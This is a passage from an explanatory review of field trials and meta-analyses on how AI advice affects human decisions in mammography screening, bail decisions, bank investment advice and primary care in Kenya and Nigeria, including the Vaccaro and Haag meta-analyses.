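Experimenters usually know the right answer to every case, but in real use the decision itself often determines whether anyone learns it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides an example from PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in the German screening programme. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. Radiologists dismissed 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw and changed their assessment after the other 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

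It is unclear whether the radiologists were right to dismiss these alerts, because a woman usually has no further tests once her radiologist has dismissed the alert. About 19% of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. If cancer was equally common among the dismissed alerts, the radiologists overlooked about 219 cancers, but they overlooked none if they could tell perfectly which alerts were false. Follow-up over two to three years should narrow this range, as missed cancers cause symptoms or show up at the next screening.

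Overrides in the other direction are easier to check. Radiologists using the AI recalled 1,905 women for further tests although the AI had tagged their mammograms as normal. Twenty of these women had cancer, so nearly all of these overrides were false alarms. Counting only the overrides with known outcomes leaves out the 1,156 dismissals and makes radiologists look bad at overriding the AI.

### Sorting mammograms by risk

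The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, a risk score from 1 to 10 determined both how many radiologists read it and how much help they got:

| AI's risk score | Radiologists | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Score |
| 8–9 | One | Score and marks on suspicious areas |
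| 10 | Two | Score and marks on suspicious areas |

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results. These include interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez reviews:

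| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found more cancers without more false alarms and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do.

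The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because the calculation includes only cancers that were detected. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so the figure with AI is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). By this count, the AI group had 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 6.76. Random assignment should have made the true numbers about equal, so roughly one woman per 1,000 in the group without AI probably had a cancer that was still undetected at the end of the follow-up. Some of these cancers will appear later, and others might never have caused harm. AI clearly helped radiologists find more cancers, but it is still unknown how many of the extra cancers needed to be found, and the trial did not measure deaths.

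In PRAIM, the AI helped radiologists only with the mammograms it rated least or most suspicious. It tagged about 57% of mammograms as normal, prepared alerts for the most suspicious 1.5% and showed nothing for the rest. Radiologists therefore didn't see uncertain predictions, which had made radiologists' judgements worse in the chest X-ray experiment. After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

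The adjustment matters because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram, and some read the "normal" ones with it and then switched to other software for the harder ones. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and the AI group had more recalls (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends heavily on the statistical model. The detection finding has separate support. The 204 cancers diagnosed after alerts amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain of 1.0, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.

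Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. The shorter reading time may be sensible, or it may reflect the reduced checking that Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters predicts. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" mammograms, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. As in the fact-checking experiment, people added little when the AI was confident.

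Neither study had a group screened by AI alone, so neither can show complementarity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system with the first radiologist's reading on 115,973 British mammograms. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers with a specificity of 94.3%, while the radiologists caught 43.7% with a specificity of 95.2%. These sensitivities are lower than MASAI's partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, which left more time for cancers to appear. When the researchers ran the system on live cases at 12 sites, they had to reset its threshold because the new images differed too much from the old ones. Accuracy on old images is therefore an uncertain guide to accuracy in use. England launched a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England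 launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Judges and risk scores

Many American judges see a risk score when deciding whether a defendant must pay bail to be released before trial. Here too, some outcomes are never observed, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Imai and colleagues got around this in Dane County, Wisconsin, by randomising whether the judge saw the score.

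Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 700 without bail, and 140 of them are arrested again. With the score, she releases 720, and 150 are arrested again. Correct releases therefore rise from 560 to 570. Random assignment should give both groups the same number of people who would be arrested again if released, and the same number who would not. The ten extra correct releases therefore mean ten fewer needless bail orders, and the ten extra bad releases mean ten fewer justified ones. The gain and the loss cancel out, so we can tell that accuracy is unchanged without knowing how accurate the judge is.

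In the field trial, the score's recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. The researchers also estimated that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made decisions worse. That comparison is harder to make because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge would not release with or without the score, so the data give only a range of possible results.

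Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges' overrides elsewhere and found less favorable results. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. The two studies covered different courts and algorithms and measured mistakes differently, so they don't settle whether judges in general should override more or less. In the second study, a rule against overrides would have improved the decisions of most judges but worsened those of the best ones, a difference that an average across all the judges would not show.

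### A banker with the final say

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving experts the final say over an AI's advice lowers its quality, as it should if they override good advice. The researchers built an AI that advised on investing in personal loans, showed its advice to bankers at one of Germany's largest savings banks and let them change it. The bankers changed the kind of advice customers got, but neither lowered nor improved its quality on average.

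The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made a first decision, received advice and decided again. Some got the AI's own advice. Others got the bankers' version and were told either that a banker and an AI had produced it or that it was purely human advice. Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially on risky loans, and earned more as a result. They followed the bankers' version about as closely when they thought it came from a banker alone.

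An additional online experiment suggests that having a banker involved made people more comfortable following the advice, although they did not expect the banker to improve it. This comfort makes people more likely to follow advice whether it is good or bad, so customers gained only because this advice was good. The bankers' changes may also explain part of the difference, since customers in the AI group saw different recommendations.

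### Alerts only for likely errors

An assistant that advises people only when it detects a likely mistake gives them fewer chances to follow bad advice. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built one with GPT-4o for its clinical officers, who have less training than doctors and provide most of Kenya's primary care. The tool checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell the clinician may open for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up the clinician must acknowledge for serious ones. The clinician can then keep the original decision or change it.

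In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common and treatment errors 13% less common among clinicians with the tool. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 50% of visits with the tool and about 57% without it.

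At first, clinicians often ignored the alerts. During the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts. The share of visits in which clinicians with the tool triggered any red alert also fell, from 45% to 35% by the end. These clinicians may have learned to practice better medicine, or only to write notes that don't trigger alerts.

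Raters who see only the notes can't easily tell these apart. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, also funded the study and took part in the analysis. A later randomised trial at the same chain, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured outcomes in 9,347 patients over 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the tool and 2.0% without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool (range 13 fewer to one more). Expert reviewers again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool.

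The trial also allows a rough check on whether such a tool can cause impairment. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. If about 40% of visits trigger a red alert, as in the first study, fewer than 2% of visits involve a bad one. Even if clinicians followed every bad alert, the harm would be small compared with the seven-point fall in treatment errors in the first study. Under-reliance was the larger problem, since clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts and ignored 23.2%, and the experts thought most of the clinicians' responses were unjustified.

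The green tick is more likely to cause harm, because a clinician may take it as approval. In the first study, raters found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the tool's last assessment of the treatment was green. Nobody has tested whether clinicians check less carefully after seeing a green tick.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, so the workers' plans had no consequences. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at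 picking the helpful ones.

Health workers who received AI feedback changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Physicians who had examined those patients thought the revised plans were little or no better, while academic physicians who read only the notes preferred them. Laboratory tests did not clearly support either view, because the feedback led workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

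Neither selective help in Kenya nor constant feedback in Nigeria did detectable harm. The tools also differed in their instructions, their users and the standard for good advice. A fair test would randomly assign clinicians to receive either alerts alone or full feedback from the same model.

### Why some field results are better

People treat advice similarly in field and laboratory studies. Radiologists dismissed half of the alerts they saw, Kenyan clinicians didn't act on many good ones, and the Nigerian health workers could hardly tell good recommendations from bad. The field results are clearly better in breast screening, where AI help led to more detected cancers and apparently no more false alarms, whereas the radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI's predictions did not improve on average.

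Design is probably the main reason. The screening programmes controlled when radiologists saw the AI's assessment and sent the riskiest cases to two people, while the chest X-ray experiment showed a prediction for every case. The AIs also differed, since programmes choose tools that have already done well in tests, and experimenters often use older models or add errors on purpose. This selection makes field results a poor guide to AI tools in general. Sánchez describes a sepsis alarm already in hospital use that had an AUC of only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it.

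Publication bias is a weaker explanation for these studies. The MASAI team registered its trial and published its planned analyses, and the Kenyan and Nigerian teams published results that must have disappointed them. But hospitals that abandon a tool rarely publish anything about it, so published research as a whole may still be too favourable to these tools.

Much of the apparent success of AI advice in primary care depends on which outcome was measured. Reviewers who read notes saw improvement in both countries, but physicians who had met the patients saw little, and the patients did not clearly recover more often. Most patients in Kenya would have recovered anyway, so better decisions could have had little measurable effect on their health.

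## Meta-analyses

The experiments and field studies described so far differ in how much AI help improved decisions. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect and look for conditions that make it larger or smaller.

Studies measure performance in different ways, so meta-analysts first convert each result into a standardised effect size. A common one, Hedges' g, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If people average 75% with AI and 70% without it, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g is 0.5. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

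A larger g doesn't always mean a larger gain in accuracy. Suppose that people's true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that AI help adds 5 points. If each person judges 10 cases, chance raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 15 points, so g is about 0.33. With 100 cases each, the standard deviation is about 7 points and g is about 0.74, although the gain is still 5 points.

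### A crossover in relative ability

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI performed. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

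The results depended heavily on who was better at the task:

| Better alone | Effect sizes | People with AI compared with unaided people | People with AI compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| People | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |

The last column compares assisted people with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Assisted people did better than unaided people when people were better on their own, but worse than the AI when the AI was better. The −0.54 in the first row is therefore a comparison with the AI, and the same people did much better than they would have done alone. In the second row, both figures compare assisted people with unaided people, and they differ slightly only because they come from separate regressions.

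The same person can produce both results without changing how she uses advice. Suppose she is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and her errors are independent of the AI's. When they disagree, she switches to the AI's answer half the time if it is right and a fifth of the time if it is wrong. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, her accuracy rises to 79%, which is higher than either achieves alone. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, it rises to 85%. This is five points below the AI alone, but she has gained ten points from the better AI, compared with four from the weaker one.

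Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the crossover may also occur because people who are better than the AI are better at deciding when to trust it. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. With the AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% on fake hotel reviews and from 81% to 90% on photos of birds. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, they achieved about 43% of the gain possible from always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's on the reviews, and 65% on the birds. This supports the suggestion, but accuracy still rose by more percentage points on the hotel reviews, where people did worse than the AI.

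AI help can impair decisions in some experiments even if it improves them on average. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that the true effects of AI help, compared with no help, have a variance of 0.40, or a standard deviation of about 0.63. If these effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.64, about one in six is below zero. By the same calculation, the share below zero is about one in ten where the AI was better than people and three in ten where people were better than the AI. Impairment is therefore most likely when the AI is relatively weak, as the break-even formula predicts.

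The true average gain may also be smaller than 0.64. Gains over unaided people were larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared the combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

Most of the effect sizes (336) came from decision tasks, where people working with AI scored 0.27 lower than people or AI alone, whichever was better. The other 34 came from creative tasks such as writing, where people working with AI scored 0.19 higher, though this gain could be due to chance. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. In one of them, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI classified the images for which its estimated reliability was higher than a person's, and people classified the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time,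 compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

### An automated meta-analysis

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published a meta-analysis of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents carry out the analysis and regularly update it. The search began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. The agents then followed citations to and from every study they accepted, which brought the total to 15,495 records. One agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. Another looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted 1,955 effect sizes.

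To qualify, a paper had to be in English, be peer-reviewed and compare the performance of unaided people with that of people using generative AI. The researchers excluded simple predictive models and simulated AIs, so many of the experiments described earlier would not qualify. Unlike the 2024 meta-analysis, this one did not require studies to test the AI alone.

People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61). They did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18), but this estimate comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The drop from −0.23 in 2024 to −0.35 is therefore weak evidence that people now use AI less well. A larger gap between the AI's ability and people's could also lower the figure, as in the example above.

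AI help again improved people's performance more when the AI was better than they were. It also helped more when people and AI divided the work, and when the AI gave explanations. Crowdworkers (people recruited for short online tasks) benefited less than others. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests. They also tested each factor separately, so some of these patterns may reflect other differences between the studies. The averages combine accuracy with speed and creative quality, so they don't measure decision accuracy alone.

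The researchers checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage. They also had a model from another company check separate random samples of 30. The model's decisions matched the agents' on 90% of abstracts and 83% of full texts. The full-text mismatches occurred because the model could not open some papers. It found no wrong numbers among the extracted effect sizes.

These samples are too small to rule out many errors. Even if one paper in ten contained a wrong number, a sample of 30 would contain none about 4% of the time. Missed studies are harder to detect. If the first agent wrongly rejected 1% of the papers it discarded, it missed about 130, and a sample of 30 would most likely contain none of them. Two models may also make the same mistakes, as a doctor and an AI may when they read the same scan.

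The original studies may have flaws too. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education. Three of the twelve reviews that supplied AutoAnalysis with its first studies were about ChatGPT and learning. The agents calculated effects from the original studies, so they did not copy any errors in the reviews' calculations, but they could not correct for badly run experiments.

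### Feedback and explanations

In the 2024 analysis, explanations did not significantly change how well people with AI performed relative to the better of the human or the AI alone. Berger and colleagues reanalysed its data to see whether explanations help when people can learn from them. They recorded whether participants received outcome feedback, that is, whether they were told the right answer during the task. Only 10 of the 74 papers included it.

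| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All effect sizes | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| AI gave explanations | +0.30 | −0.31 |

The effect sizes compare people using AI with either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Across all of them, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. It is stronger where the AI gave explanations, with data 21 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it didn't. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right.

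The +0.30 rests on 24 effect sizes from four papers and could be due to chance. None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the difference may come from the tasks or the AIs. The direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time. Li and Steyvers's experiment with moving dots showed that people can learn from feedback how to read an AI's confidence, so feedback could plausibly make AI help more valuable. But feedback can also improve people's unaided performance, as it may have done in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, so the benefit of AI help doesn't necessarily grow.

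*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) measured the effect of explanations more directly by comparing groups within the same experiments. It covered 33 studies from 27 articles, all on tasks with right and wrong answers. People who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did better than unaided people (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who saw the AI's answer alone (g = 0.09). The second difference is about one percentage point of accuracy if individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 to 15 points.

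Even this small advantage may be too large. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common problems were unclear random assignment and the exclusion of participants after the experiment had begun. The apparent benefit of explanations was larger in the weaker studies:

| Risk of bias | Explained AI compared with AI alone | Explained AI compared with no help |
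|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| High | 0.28 | – |

Here "AI alone" means that people saw the AI's answer without an explanation. When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the benefit of explanations fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The benefit of AI help over no help did not fall in this way, so poor study quality probably does not explain the overall benefit of AI help.

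Haag found no significant difference between explanations that highlight important inputs, show similar cases or describe what would have changed the AI's answer. Current language models can instead write an argument that a person can check, as ChatGPT-5 did for the law-school questions. Haag's average provides little evidence about such arguments.

### Averages across different experiments

None of these analyses can show how accuracy changes with the level of assistance. Berger and colleagues classified the AI's role in the 370 effect sizes of the 2024 analysis. The AI proposed one answer in 283, proposed several in 85, and acted unless the person stopped it in 2. All 370 came from laboratory or online experiments. Few experiments compare several levels on the same task, as Dreyfuss and Hoong did with loans, so a meta-analyst would mostly have to compare levels across experiments that also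 differ in other ways.

Such comparisons can produce a curve that exists in none of the experiments. Suppose that AI help raises accuracy by the following numbers of points:

| Help | Weak AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | 1 | 6 |
| Evidence | 2 | 9 |
| Verdict | 3 | 12 |

More help is better with either AI. But if researchers had tested hints and verdicts only with the strong AI, and evidence only with the weak one, the average gains would be 6 points for hints, 2 for evidence and 12 for verdicts, so the middle level would look like the worst choice. Averages can also hide that the middle level is best on some tasks and worst on others. If evidence were five points better than both hints and verdicts on half of the tasks, and five points worse on the other half, the three averages would be equal.

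In the 2024 data, people with AI improved relative to the better of the person or the AI working alone, from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 in those from 2023. This is most likely because the AIs in the later experiments had a smaller lead over the participants, not because people had learned to work with AI. The advantage of people with AI over unaided people changed much less, from 0.64 to 0.81, while their performance relative to the AI alone went from −0.21 to +0.67.

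Results also vary widely between studies. In both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, over 90% of the variation in effect sizes reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance differences between samples of people. The relative ability of people and AI explains some of this variation, but much is unexplained, so the average effect is a poor prediction for any particular AI and task. Comparing groups within each experiment, as Haag did for explanations and Onnasch and colleagues did for degrees of automation, at least keeps the task and the participants similar.
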